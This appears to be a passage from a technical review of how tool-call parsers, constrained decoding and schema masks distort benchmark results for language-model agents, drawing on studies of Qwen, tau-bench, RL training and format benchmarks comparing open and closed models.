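A fixed parser fault need not affect all models equally. Wang and Sang gave five sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder 100 programming problems and a single tool, `run_tests`, which takes a program and reports whether it passes. Using the tool was optional. As a comparison, they ran the general-purpose Qwen2.5-Instruct models with the same template, parser and problems. The table gives counts per 100 problems:

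| Size | Coder: parsed | Coder: unparsed but call-like | Instruct: parsed | Instruct: unparsed but call-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3B | 0 | 4 | 11 | 56 |
| 7B | 0 | 21 | 63 | 21 |
| 14B | 0 | 36 | 77 | 19 |
| 32B | 0 | 80 | 88 | 8 |

The server recorded no attempts by any Coder model to use the tool, but in the raw text attempts rose from none at 1.5 billion parameters to 80 at 32 billion. The larger models attempt tool use far more often and lose more as a result, so a benchmark on this server would wrongly show that tool use doesn't improve with size. On a random sample of 300 problems, the counts were 0, 4, 30, 40 and 81 per 100, so the trend holds, although the figure for the 7B model is clearly less stable than the others.

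At 32B, Coder solved 68 of the problems and Instruct 65, even though Coder never received a test result. Ranking the two by tool-call rate would put Instruct first, with a rate of 88 to Coder's 0.

The zero score is fair for the smallest Coder model. When Wang and Sang changed the prompt to require the tool, a lenient parser found 52 call-like outputs from that model, but all of them called the function that the problem had asked it to write, not `run_tests`. The stricter prompt also cut the number of solved problems from 31 to 15, while the number of parsed calls stayed at zero. Firmer instructions, an obvious response to an empty tool-call record, therefore made the model look incapable as well as unwilling to use the tool.

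The Instruct results show that unparsed calls can have several causes even on one server. Of the 89 unparsed outputs from the 3B model, 22 had no tags. In 41, the tags were present but the JSON was broken, usually because the model had put Python code into a JSON string without escaping the quotation marks or line breaks. The remaining 26 contained valid JSON followed by extra text, which the parser's JSON reader rejects. The broken JSON is the model's error, but the 26 failures from trailing text are harder to attribute to either the model or the parser, since a slightly more tolerant parser would have accepted those outputs.

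To see what happens when the model's format fits the parser, Wang and Sang ran four sizes of Qwen3, a newer family that does write the Hermes tags. Before the run, they recorded the prediction that the server would parse some calls at every size:

| Qwen3 size | Parsed, of 100 | Unparsed but call-like, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 86 | 1 |
| 1.7B | 44 | 1 |
| 4B | 70 | 2 |
| 8B | 97 | 0 |

As predicted, the Qwen3 models lost almost no calls, whereas 7B Coder, which is about the same size as the 8B Qwen3 model, had lost 21. This supports the view that the mismatch caused the growing undercount, but it isn't a clean test, because the model family changed together with the format, the Qwen3 series stops at 8B, and its models ran with thinking switched off. The Instruct comparison is somewhat stronger evidence, since those models share a lineage and a template with Coder. No one has yet repeated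 the size comparison with a second mismatched family or on a task other than programming.

### How reliable the count of unparsed calls is

The rising Coder counts depend on a rule-based classifier that automatically detects attempted calls in text. It searches for the name `run_tests` followed by an argument called `code` whose content resembles Python. It doesn't check that the JSON is valid or that the program runs. Wang and Sang validated the classifier on 98 outputs, of which it had flagged 40, rejected 30 and marked 28 as borderline.

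In the first round of validation, a human annotator disagreed with the classifier on 13 outputs. Wang and Sang had those 13 reviewed, and the review changed 10 verdicts, all in the classifier's favour. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, rose from 0.713 to 0.936. They discarded the higher figure as evidence because a review of only the disagreements could raise agreement but not lower it.

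They then added a second annotator, who read the full outputs without seeing the classifier's verdicts. A third person settled the 15 cases where the two annotators and the classifier did not all agree, and ruled against the classifier in 6. The classifier's kappa against these final labels was 0.871. The first annotator had seen some outputs cut short, but the two annotators agreed on 61 of the 62 outputs for which they had read identical text.

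Of the 40 outputs the classifier flagged, 36 contained real attempts, a precision of 90%. If that precision holds for the 32B model, about 72 of its 80 flagged outputs contain real attempts. The classifier can also miss calls, because the stored text stops at 4,000 characters and 18 of the 32B model's 100 outputs reached that limit. A looser rule that accepts any bare JSON found a call in all 100. The true count for the 32B model could therefore be higher or lower than 80, but errors of this size cannot explain a rise from 0 to about 80.

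### Many more actions, few more solved tasks

The next benchmark gives much less reason than BFCL to think that repairing the parser reveals a capable agent. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on customer service. The agent talks to a customer played by another language model, looks up and changes records through tools, and has to follow a written company policy. A task counts as solved if the database ends up in the one correct state and the agent has told the customer any required information.

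Wang and Sang ran the 7B Coder model on all 115 retail tasks:

| | Documented setup | Dedicated setup |
|---|---|---|
| Executed tool calls | 0 | 636 |
| Tasks with at least one executed call | 0 | 103 |
| Turns with an unparsed call-like output | 789 | 6 |
| Solved tasks | 7 | 10 |

The agent went from no actions to more than five per task and solved three more tasks. No task went the other way. If the repair made no difference, each of the three changed results would be like a coin toss, and the chance that all three fall on the same side is

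2 × 0.5³ = 0.25.

This is far from statistical significance, and Wang and Sang make no claim that the repair improved the outcome.

The agent solved seven tasks without making any tool calls, probably because some τ-bench tasks require no change to the database and no particular statement to the customer, for example when the agent should refuse a request. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), an audit of agent tests, describes this problem and reports that an agent that does nothing passes 6.0% of the retail tasks, or about 7 of 115. If these are the same seven, the documented setup solved no tasks that a do-nothing agent would fail, and the repaired agent solved 3 of the other 108.

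The model's zero score was therefore roughly right, although the run that produced it was invalid. The model would not have scored well even without losing the 789 calls. The absolute scores should be read with some caution because Llama 3.1 8B, a small local model, played the customer, while the original benchmark used GPT-4. A confused customer can make a task harder for any agent, so these scores can't be compared directly with the roughly 61% that Yao and colleagues reported for GPT-4o on the retail tasks.

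The programming problems showed a similar result, with a somewhat larger gain. For 7B Coder, the dedicated setup raised parsed calls from 0 to 84 per 100 and solved problems from 53 to 62. Sixteen problems went from failure to success, and seven went from success to failure. On the larger random sample, solved problems rose from 160 to 178 of 300 (p = 0.0385). Wang and Sang made 27 comparisons, so they required a p-value below 0.05 / 27 ≈ 0.00185, and this result doesn't meet that threshold. A real improvement of a few points is quite possible, but the data don't establish it.

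The repaired setup gives a valid score for one interface, but the model solved more problems when it wrote its actions as plain lines of text, in a format called ReAct. In the random sample, it solved 59 problems with ReAct that it had failed with the repaired setup, and failed 18 that it had solved. The net gain of 41 problems easily passes the stricter threshold.

The dedicated setup doesn't work reliably across the model family either. It recovered 84 calls per 100 from the 7B model but only 1 per 100 from the 3B model, which output code directly instead of following the examples.

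### Training with and without a working parser

Reinforcement learning uses the same chain of software as an evaluation. The model attempts a problem, a program scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. If the parser drops the tool calls, the model never receives their results during training. Wang and Sang trained the 7B Coder model twice for 150 steps, with the same data, prompt and random seed, and changed only the parser. They had to change it inside verl, the training software, because verl parses tool calls itself and doesn't use any parser installed on the vLLM server.

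With the mismatched parser, the model produced 8,689 call-like outputs during training, but only 10 calls ran. With the repaired parser, 16,844 calls ran, and the model received a result for each.

The researchers tested both trained models on 542 programming problems that were not in the training data. The test program ran each model's code automatically and showed it the results for up to four attempts, so the outcome did not depend on any tool-call parser. Both models solved 430 problems before training. Afterward, the model trained with the mismatched parser solved 430 and the one trained with the repaired parser solved 427. That difference is about as large as measurement noise. When a crash forced the researchers to resume the repaired run from step 90, a repeat of the evaluation at that step differed by two problems.

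In a second test, the models could choose whether to call the tool. Both trained models solved 248 problems, compared with 239 for the untrained one. They rarely called the tool, doing so on 50 problems after training with the mismatched parser and 47 after training with the repaired one, so training with 16,000 executed calls had not made the model more likely to test its code.

One reason may be that the model gains little from test results. Before training, 124 of its 542 programs failed on the first attempt, and seeing the errors helped it fix only 12 of them. The reward also depended only on how many tests the final program passed, so a model could improve its score by writing better first drafts without using the tool. Wang and Sang suggest other possible causes, including the short training run and the different form of the feedback in the first test, but they cannot separate the causes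 with their data.

The result doesn't rule out a benefit from training with a working parser. In the second test, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two trained models runs from −3.47 to +3.47 percentage points, so a gain of up to about 19 problems remains possible. The experiment also used only one random seed and LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. A longer run with several seeds could show a benefit.

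## Forcing valid JSON: blocked tool calls and the dispute over answer quality

In the Qwen2.5-Coder case, the parser dropped calls that the model had already written, so a search of the raw text could recover them. Constrained decoding acts earlier, while the model is still writing. If the constraint blocks a tool call, the raw text contains no call to recover, and the failure is even easier to mistake for the model not using its tools.

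### How a schema blocks tokens

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. The serving stack converts the logits into probabilities and picks a token. Constrained decoding limits which tokens it can pick. When a request includes a JSON Schema, a library such as XGrammar compiles the schema into a grammar, which works as a set of states. Each state represents a position in the output, such as the start of the response or the start of a value, and determines which tokens are allowed next. The software sets the logits of all other tokens to minus infinity before the serving stack picks one. The chosen token then determines the next state.

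The following example uses invented numbers and a vocabulary of only three tokens. The output must be a JSON object, and the model is about to write its first token:

| Token | Logit | Probability | Logit after masking | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| opening tool-call tag | 5 | 86.7% | −∞ | 0% |
| `{` | 3 | 11.7% | 3 | 100% |
| `The` | 1 | 1.6% | −∞ | 0% |

A token's probability is proportional to e raised to the power of its logit, so a logit of minus infinity gives a probability of exactly zero. The model would have started a tool call 87% of the time without the mask, but with it the model always writes an opening brace, and the output doesn't show that a tool call had been more likely.

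Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give the general rule. The mask divides the probability of each permitted token by Z, the total probability that the model gave to all permitted tokens (0.117 in the example). An answer Y of T tokens that fits the schema then has the probability

P_masked(Y) = P(Y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T).

Z is never larger than 1, so dividing by it either raises the probability or leaves it unchanged. Masking therefore never makes the correct answer less likely, as long as the schema permits that answer and the prompt and any earlier reasoning stay the same. If the schema doesn't permit the answer, its probability falls to zero. In an agent run, the correct next output is often a tool call, which a schema written for the final answer usually doesn't permit.

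### Six models that stopped calling tools

Li, Zhang and Lv (2026), in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, ran into this problem in a production agent. The agent repeatedly skipped its searches when the developers required structured answers, and resumed searching when they dropped the requirement. To reproduce the failure, the researchers gave seven models an inquiry from an American importer of LED strip lights. In the system prompt, they instructed each model to search the web for the buyer's background and a knowledge base for product standards. Each model ran the task five times with only the tools, five times with only a four-field answer schema, and five times with both.

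The six open-weight models, which had 20 billion to 397 billion parameters, called tools in every run without the schema and in none of the runs with it. OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.4-mini called tools in both conditions. When given the schema but no tools, the open-weight models wrote valid JSON in every run, except for one failure by Qwen3.6-35B on vLLM.

A grader who read only the answers the models gave instead would probably be misled into recording laziness or fabrication. gpt-oss-20b mostly returned the required fields containing empty lists. Qwen3.5-122B filled the field for the buyer's background with the words "Simulated Web Search Results". In some outputs, a field indicated that a search was needed, but no search followed.

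Li and colleagues then traced the schema through the source code of SGLang 0.5.9, where XGrammar compiles it and produces the mask. They checked a handful of tokens at three positions. The mask allowed only the opening brace at the start of the response, and only the quotation mark at the start of a key or a value. It blocked `<`, the first character of Qwen's tool-call tag, at all three positions.

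The paper also states that JSON never permits this character, which is wrong because a JSON string can contain it. The mistake doesn't affect the conclusion, because the response has to begin with a brace, and by the time the model is inside a string, it is already writing its final answer.

### Is the model or the mask to blame?

The paper is inconsistent about why the calls went missing. It attributes the problem mainly to the models in one place, because the calls disappeared on both SGLang and vLLM, but elsewhere describes it as a direct consequence of the mask. It also proposes "Constraint Priority Inversion", the hypothesis that models facing several demands prioritize the schema over the action.

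The comparison of the two servers can't show which explanation is right, since both used XGrammar for their constraints. The failed attempts at fine-tuning are more informative. Li and colleagues trained variants of the model on up to 6,000 examples, and also tried reinforcement learning, but no variant called a tool while the schema was on. A mask would produce this result, because it overwrites the logits that training changes. In the three-token example, training could raise the tag's logit from 5 to 50 and the model would still write a brace. Explicit instructions to use the tools also had no effect, and neither did the API setting that requires a tool call. If the cause were only a trade-off between competing demands, some of these interventions should have restored at least a few calls.

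For Qwen on SGLang, then, the mask is almost certainly the cause. The evidence for the other models is thinner. All five runs in each condition used the same prompt, and a model that calls tools 45% of the time would still have a 5% chance of making no call in five runs:

(1 − 0.45)^5 ≈ 0.05.

A drop from five out of five to none out of five is unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.008 by Fisher's exact test), but it doesn't establish that the true rate is zero. Only Qwen3.6-35B was tested more extensively, and it made no tool calls in more than 200 further queries about ten companies and eight markets.

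The researchers also traced the mask only for Qwen's tool-call syntax. gpt-oss writes its calls in the Harmony format, and two of the largest Qwen models ran on cloud services, where the serving software may differ. The same explanation probably applies to these models, because the schema allowed only four named fields. Even tool calls written as plain JSON would be blocked, since "name" and "arguments" were not among those fields.

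A simple experiment could separate the two explanations by describing the schema in the prompt but turning off the mask. If the tool calls came back, the mask was responsible; otherwise, the models were. Recording the logits before masking would be even more direct. Li and colleagues did neither, and they acknowledge that they can't tell from their trace whether the models would have tried to call a tool.

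Li and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may apply the schema only to the final answer, leaving GPT-5.4-mini free to call tools before that. Its result therefore doesn't show that it is a better agent either. An evaluator who sent the same request to every model would still measure a tool-use rate of 100% for the closed model and 0% for all the open ones.

### Running the task in two passes

As a remedy, Li and colleagues propose using the two features one after the other. In the first pass, the model has its tools and no schema, so it can search as often as it needs to. The harness collects the results and adds them to the context. In the second pass, the model has the schema but no tools and writes the final answer. The weights and the serving software stay the same.

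In the production agent, the share of sessions with tool calls rose from 0% to 100%, with five to eight calls per session, and all the answers were still valid JSON. The paper also reports that end-to-end success rose from 0% to 100%, but it defines success as at least one tool call followed by valid JSON, which doesn't measure whether the answers were right.

The second pass requires an extra model call, in which the model has to read the original request and all the tool results again. A grammar that permits either a tool call or the final object would avoid the extra call, and Li and colleagues recommend that serving frameworks support one. In a benchmark, the simplest solution may be to drop the schema and let the agent submit its answer through a tool, as Inspect's standard loop does.

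### A constraint that improved tool use

Enforcement can also improve an agent. Wang and Sang gave Llama 3.1 8B their 100 programming problems and one tool, `run_tests`. On 22 of them, the model tried to call the function the problem had asked it to write, which wasn't an available tool. A more detailed tool description left the number of wrong calls almost unchanged, and a prompt that made the model first write down its thoughts raised the number to 59.

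The researchers then set `strict: true`, which limits a call to the tools on offer and to arguments that fit their schemas:

| Llama 3.1 8B, per 100 problems | Without strict mode | With strict mode |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to the wrong tool | 22 | 0 |
| Problems with a valid tool execution | 73 | 97 |
| Solved on the first attempt | 33 | 46 |
| Solved in the end | 44 | 61 |

Most of the gain appeared on the first attempt, before the model had seen any test results. The improvement from 44 to 61 problems solved passes the study's strict threshold for significance, but this depends somewhat on the baseline. With a shorter prompt and no strict mode, the model solved 49 problems, and the 12-problem difference between that and 61 doesn't pass the threshold.

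Both studies used token masking but got opposite results. In Li and colleagues' test, the schema applied to the whole response from its first token and excluded the correct action, whereas strict mode applied to the tool call and excluded only actions that couldn't succeed. Kimi's "Enforcer" is the second kind of constraint. An evaluator therefore needs to know whether a constraint is on, when it starts and which part of the output it covers.

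### The 2024 dispute over reasoning

An older dispute concerns answer quality. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported that models reason worse when they have to answer in a fixed format. The paper compared plain-text answers with three methods: written instructions to use a format such as JSON, the API's JSON mode, and a two-step method in which the model answers in plain text and then converts the answer. The reasoning tasks were GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), Last Letter (joining the last letters of four names) and Shuffled Objects (tracking items through a series of swaps).

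On GSM8K, Llama 3 8B scored 75% in plain text, 65% when the prompt asked for JSON, and 49% when the prompt also specified the fields. The two-step method scored about as well as plain text for most models. On classification tasks, where the model only has to choose a label, JSON mode often did as well as plain text or better.

Part of the loss came from the order of the fields. In JSON mode, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the "answer" field before the "reason" field in all its Last Letter responses, so it had to give an answer before writing any reasoning.

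The company .txt, which develops the constrained decoding library Outlines, published a sharp reply, Kurt's *Say What You Mean*. It showed that one of the JSON-mode prompts told the model to "use the tool" but didn't name a tool, describe the fields or mention JSON. With better prompts, Llama 3 8B scored slightly higher with constraints than without them on all three tasks: 78% against 77% on GSM8K, 77% against 73% on Last Letter, and 44% against 41% on Shuffled Objects.

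Kurt also examined how Tam and colleagues had extracted the plain-text answers, which they did with another language model, Claude 3 Haiku. On one set of saved Last Letter responses, measured accuracy was 35% with a strict text pattern, 57% with Claude, and 61% with a more flexible set of patterns. The choice of parser alone changed the score by up to 26 points, more than many of the effects in dispute.

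The company has an obvious interest in the result, but an independent test confirmed that careful prompting explained the loss for Llama. Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, reran the three tasks and then tried the same approach on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Careful prompting did not explain that model's loss on Shuffled Objects, where it scored 95% in plain text and 90% with an enforced schema. When the prompt included three worked examples, the scores were 93% and 66%. On GSM8K and Last Letter, the format made little difference.

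### Looking ahead instead of only at the next token

A mask can also distort an answer because it checks only whether the next token is valid. Suppose a model begins its answer with A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time. After A, it continues in a valid way only one time in ten, and after B it always does. The mask permits both beginnings and then forces the continuation of A into a valid form, so 60% of the final answers start with A.

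A harness that rejects invalid output and tries again gets a different mixture. The model produces a valid answer starting with A 6% of the time and one starting with B 40% of the time, so the share of accepted answers that start with B is

0.40 / (0.06 + 0.40) ≈ 87%.

If B is correct, the chance of success with the mask is 40%, the same as for a single attempt without it, which is consistent with the proof by Nguyen and colleagues. Retrying without the mask would have raised the chance to 87%, so whether masking helps depends partly on the harness's retry policy.

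In *Decoupling Task-Solving and Output Formatting in LLM Generation*, Deng, Kung and Peng (2025) give the language model only the task and use a separate, much simpler statistical model for the format. For each possible next token, the simpler model estimates how likely the finished text is to fit the format, and the method multiplies that estimate by the language model's probability for the token. In the example above, A would get 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and B would get 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, the same ratio as with retries. The researchers trained the simpler model on more than a million responses from the language model.

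Their results on GSM8K also show what an ordinary mask does:

| Accuracy on GSM8K, % | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text, no mask | 82.3 | 83.6 | 90.5 |
| Plain text, mask | 81.3 | 82.7 | 88.3 |
| JSON, no mask | 51.8 | 74.8 | 61.4 |
| JSON, mask | 75.7 | 79.0 | 90.6 |
| Plain text, look-ahead method | 85.2 | 88.6 | 91.7 |

Without a mask, Llama and Qwen3 wrote JSON in the required form only about two thirds of the time, which accounts for much of their low scores. Adding the mask raised Llama's score by 24 points and Qwen3's by 29. Llama still did worse in JSON than in plain text, while Qwen3 did equally well in both. The look-ahead method beat the plain-text mask by 3 to 6 points, but this gain is weak evidence about JSON because on this task the method only had to include the phrase "The final answer is".

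### Separating the request from the mask

The 2024 studies often changed two things at once, both asking for a format and enforcing it. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated the two. It tested six open-weight models with 3 billion to 32 billion parameters on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles. The models answered in free text, in a requested format (JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX) without a mask to enforce it, and in the same format with a mask.

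The six models, three benchmarks and four formats give 72 combinations. The format had a statistically significant effect in 39 of them, and in 36 of those the effect was already there without the mask. Averaged over all the combinations, the figures were:

| | Free text | Format requested | Format requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid format | not applicable | 55.7% | 92.2% |
| Correct answers | 61.5% | 57.3% | 55.7% |

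Most of the loss thus comes from the request. Lee and colleagues found that shorter responses are a likely reason. The structured response was shorter than the free one in 71% of pairs, and answers changed from right to wrong most often where the length changed most. The models seem to skip some of their working when they write structured responses. This evidence is correlational, but tests of two remedies support the explanation. When a model answered freely first and converted the answer in a second turn, accuracy rose significantly in 42 of the 72 combinations and fell in 2. Letting the model think before a structured answer helped in 43 and hurt in 11.

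Part of the apparent loss came from the scoring. The researchers first extracted the mathematics answers with fixed rules, which often missed correct answers inside the markup, and found an average loss of 10.1 points. When they had a language model compare the answers instead, the average loss was 6.6 points.

A mask alone can still sharply reduce accuracy. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano scored 89% on the mathematics problems in free text, nearly as much when the prompt asked for XML, and about 30% when XML was enforced. Under enforcement, it wrote placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of answers. The older GPT-5-nano scored 87% on one of the same enforced prompts, so the problem is how GPT-5.4-nano responds to this kind of constraint.

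### Why two careful studies disagree about masking

Nguyen and colleagues also kept the prompt the same with and without a mask, but found that masking matched or improved accuracy. They tested ten open models of up to 27 billion parameters on mathematics and letter puzzles, and used an eleventh to extract answers. Some gains were very large. On GSM8K, Gemma 2 9B scored 0% when the prompt only asked for JSON and 87% when a mask also enforced it.

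Lee and colleagues accept a correct answer even if its format is invalid, whereas Nguyen and colleagues count it as wrong. In the latter study, only 0.2% of Gemma's responses had the required form without the mask. Nguyen and colleagues describe two common failures, in which the model writes its working before the JSON or wraps valid JSON in a Markdown code block. Many harnesses remove such a code block automatically, so the mask would probably raise scores much less on them.

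The averages from Lee and colleagues show how much the scoring rule matters. If valid and invalid responses were equally accurate, a strict parser would give the unmasked models a score of about

0.557 × 57.3% ≈ 32%

and the masked models about

0.922 × 55.7% ≈ 51%.

The same responses would then show a 19-point gain from masking instead of a 1.6-point loss. An agent harness usually resembles the strict parser.

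Nguyen and colleagues also distinguished two kinds of constraint. A format constraint enforces only the structure, while a validity constraint adds something known about the answer, such as that it must have exactly four letters. On Last Letter, they let Llama 3 8B reason freely and constrained only the final JSON. It scored 53.6% both without a mask and with the format constraint, and 71.0% with the validity constraint. The whole gain came from the added information, much as strict mode helped Llama 3.1 by excluding tools that didn't exist.

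The position of the reasoning mattered even more. When Llama 3 8B had to reason inside a JSON field, it scored 2.0% on the same task, even with both constraints. The newer Qwen3.5 9B scored 88.9% with its reasoning inside the JSON and 92.8% with free reasoning first. These results agree with Lee and colleagues' finding that enforcing a format can't repair reasoning that the format has already disturbed. The proof that masking does no harm doesn't apply here because it holds the reasoning fixed.

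### Valid objects with wrong contents

For an agent, the worst result of a constraint is a valid call that does the wrong thing, because no parser will reject it. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, measured how often this happens with small models that can run on a phone or laptop. Three models with 0.5 billion to 1.7 billion parameters solved simple problems in arithmetic, logic and similar tasks. Ray compared a prompt that asked for JSON with an enforced schema that had room only for the answer:

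| | JSON requested | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid format | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Correct answers | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Correct answers in a usable object | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid format, wrong answer | 49.5% | 88.9% |

The second and third rows lead to different conclusions. Under the schema, the models gave the correct answer less often overall, but they gave it in usable JSON about as often. In arithmetic, when the prompt asked for JSON, the models gave the correct answer 32.2% of the time but put it in a usable object only 3.3% of the time. Nearly all their correct answers came in responses that broke the format, plausibly because the models were writing out their working, which the answer-only schema prevents.

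The effect also varied between models. SmolLM2 became more accurate with the schema, because it was poor at producing JSON without one.

In Ray's tool-call test, Qwen2.5 1.5B had to create 200 calendar entries from requests that stated the date, time, duration, attendee and topic. Every entry was valid both with the prompt alone and with the enforced schema, but the share of correct entries fell from 91.5% with the prompt alone to 48.0% with the schema. All 104 incorrect entries produced with the schema had the wrong duration. In one of them, a request for a 30-minute meeting produced a 180-minute entry, which a calendar would accept.

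This result is hard to reconcile with the proof by Nguyen and colleagues. If the model's unconstrained output always fits the schema, a mask that enforces only that schema has almost nothing to remove. The grammar may have been stricter than the validity check, since grammars often fix the order of fields or the spacing, while a validator accepts any order. The two runs may also have differed in some other way. Ray doesn't report which tokens the mask removed, so the cause is unknown, and the 43.5-point loss may be specific to this setup.

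Ray recommends that models "reason free, constrain late", which is also the principle behind the two-pass method. In a smaller test with four models, 40.7% of answers were correct when they were converted to JSON after the model had solved the problem, compared with 26.8% for the answer-only schema. The test had only 20 examples per task for each model, but the result is in the same direction as the second-turn results of Lee and colleagues.

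A model's size is a poor guide to whether its outputs should be constrained, so evaluators have to test each model with the constraint on and off. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) found that a structured prompting technique made no difference to strong models and severely harmed weaker ones. *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), a benchmark of models that write data in several formats, found the reverse. Constrained decoding raised one weak model from 0% to 75%, while Hermes-4-405B, a much larger open-weight model, fell from 92.5% to 35.0% on its first attempts.

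## Are open-weight models worse at formats? Evidence from open and closed models

The format failures described so far came from templates, parsers and constraints, but a model can also be bad at following a format. The small open-weight models of 2024 and early 2025 were clearly worse at following formats than the closed models of the time. In 2026, open-weight and closed models are nearly level, at least for plain JSON, though individual models of both kinds have their own peculiar weaknesses.

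### StructEval: small open models against large closed ones

*StructEval* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models on 2,035 exercises in 18 formats. In some of the 44 task types, the model produces output in a given format from a description (generation), and in the others it converts one format into another (conversion). The text formats include JSON, YAML and TOML (a format for configuration files). The visual formats are code that a program can render, for example as a web page or a diagram.

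For text formats, the score is

0.2 × syntax + 0.8 × keywords,

where syntax is 1 if a parser can read the output and 0 if not, and keywords is the share of required fields that appear in the right place. For visual formats, syntax again counts for 20% and keywords for 10%. The other 70% comes from questions about the rendered image, which GPT-4.1-mini checks.

A model whose outputs all parse but contain only 70% of the required fields would score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.76, so a score of 76 doesn't mean that 24% of the outputs were malformed. A press article, *Even the best AI coding tools get structured outputs wrong* (2026), makes this mistake when it converts the top scores into a 25% error rate.

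| Score | Qwen3-4B (best open) | GPT-4o (best closed) | Mean of 6 open | Mean of 6 closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, generation | 65.0 | 91.5 | 55.4 | 85.4 |
| Text, conversion | 81.1 | 74.0 | 61.7 | 75.6 |
| Visual, generation | 57.0 | 65.4 | 51.3 | 60.7 |
| Visual, conversion | 65.1 | 73.2 | 56.4 | 68.1 |
| Overall | 67.0 | 76.0 | 56.2 | 72.5 |

The largest gap between the open and closed models is 30 points, in text generation, and TOML accounts for 13 of those points. The open models averaged 8.6 on TOML and the closed models 75.8. Since valid syntax is worth 20 points, at most 43% of the open models' TOML outputs could have parsed. This weakness is real but narrow, and few agents have to write TOML. Qwen3-4B beat five of the six closed models on the text conversion tasks, none of which requires TOML output.

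The benchmark's prompt requires models to put their output between two markers, which also lowered some scores. Phi-3-mini, the lowest scorer, often misspelled the closing marker when it converted TOML to YAML. Jiang and colleagues count this among the model's structural errors, although a misspelled marker is weak evidence about the quality of its YAML.

None of the open models has more than 8 billion parameters, so the comparison mixes up openness with size. The models are also old. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o date from 2024, and even Qwen3-4B is from spring 2025.

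### Newer models on a 2026 benchmark

Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, tested 21 newer models with up to 358 billion parameters. Each model read a text and a question and had to fill in a JSON object that matched a given schema. The table shows a selection of results for the 5,000 records from written sources:

| Model | Weights | Output fits the schema, % | Correct values, % |
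|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | closed | 99.9 | 82.5 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | open | 99.1 | 77.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | closed | 98.4 | 80.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | open | 97.4 | 82.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | open | 97.2 | 83.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | closed | 95.1 | 80.0 |
| Ministral-3-14B | open | 90.9 | 72.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | open | 85.8 | 69.3 |

The benchmark comes from JigsawStack, which included its own model, Interfaze-Beta. Excluding that model, the median share of outputs that fit the schema is 98.3% for the seven closed models and 97.4% for the thirteen open ones. Two open models had the highest accuracy on values, but they led GPT-5.4 by half a point or less.

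GPT-OSS-20B is the outlier. A parser could not read 659 of its 5,000 responses, and the benchmark scores the values in an invalid response as zero. Dividing correct values by valid outputs gives about 69.3 / 85.8 ≈ 81%, close to GPT-5.4's 83%. This overstates the model's accuracy if its failures fell mostly on the harder records, but format still seems to explain most of the 13-point gap between the two models. It is less clear whether the model is to blame, because it normally reasons before it answers and the benchmark limited every response to 2,048 tokens, so some of the unreadable outputs may be unfinished.

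The benchmark shows that most current open models can write a valid object when asked for one. This is only part of what an agent has to do, and the benchmark doesn't involve tools or long conversations.

### Closed models with bad habits

Closed models also make format errors when used without constrained decoding. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) tested nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic this way, with the schema written in the prompt. A strict validator rejected 3.5% of attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol and 66.1% of those by Claude Haiku 4.5.

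Haiku wrapped its JSON in a Markdown code block on all 475 first attempts, and the validator rejected every one. Claude Sonnet 5 did the same in 41 of 313 attempts, while the older Sonnet 4.6 never did it in 502. In 29 of its 40 failures, GPT-4o returned the schema itself instead of data that fit it.

Only 48% of the outputs wrapped in code blocks passed after Verma removed the wrapper. Nearly all the others broke a length limit, a failure that did not appear in the original parsing error.

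The pipeline allowed three retries at each of its three steps. With these retries, Haiku completed 142 of its 166 runs, using about nine attempts per completed run instead of the minimum of three. A harness without retries would have recorded zero for Haiku.

### HEAT-24: a longer prompt breaks a tie

Prompt wording can also change which model looks better at formats. Cho (2026), in *It's Not the Capability*, ran six models on HEAT-24, a set of 24 small tasks in a workspace of twelve files. In some tasks, the model returns information from the files as JSON, and in others it repairs or edits files. The models have no tools. The prompt contains all the files, and the model writes any changed file between markers for a program to apply.

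Cho varied only the instructions around the task. The light prompt has two lines, one giving a role and the other the task. The balanced prompt adds a list of permitted files and four steps: plan, execute, check and respond. The strict prompt has six stages, success criteria and a description of how the program will verify the result.

| Tasks solved, % | Weights | Light | Balanced | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
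| Gemini 2.5 Flash | closed | 95.8 | 58.3 | 66.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | open | 95.8 | 95.8 | 87.5 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | open | 87.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |
| Gemma 4 (2B) | open | 91.7 | 91.7 | 91.7 |
| Qwen3.5 (2B) | open | 0.0 | 58.3 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | open | 16.7 | 4.2 | 20.8 |

With the light prompt, Gemini and GPT-OSS-120B tied at 23 of 24 tasks. With the balanced prompt, GPT-OSS-120B led by 37.5 points, and all ten of Gemini's failures were format violations. Gemini scored 100% on file edits and repairs under every prompt, but its score on tasks that required reporting facts from the files as JSON fell from 100% with the light prompt to 0% with the strict one.

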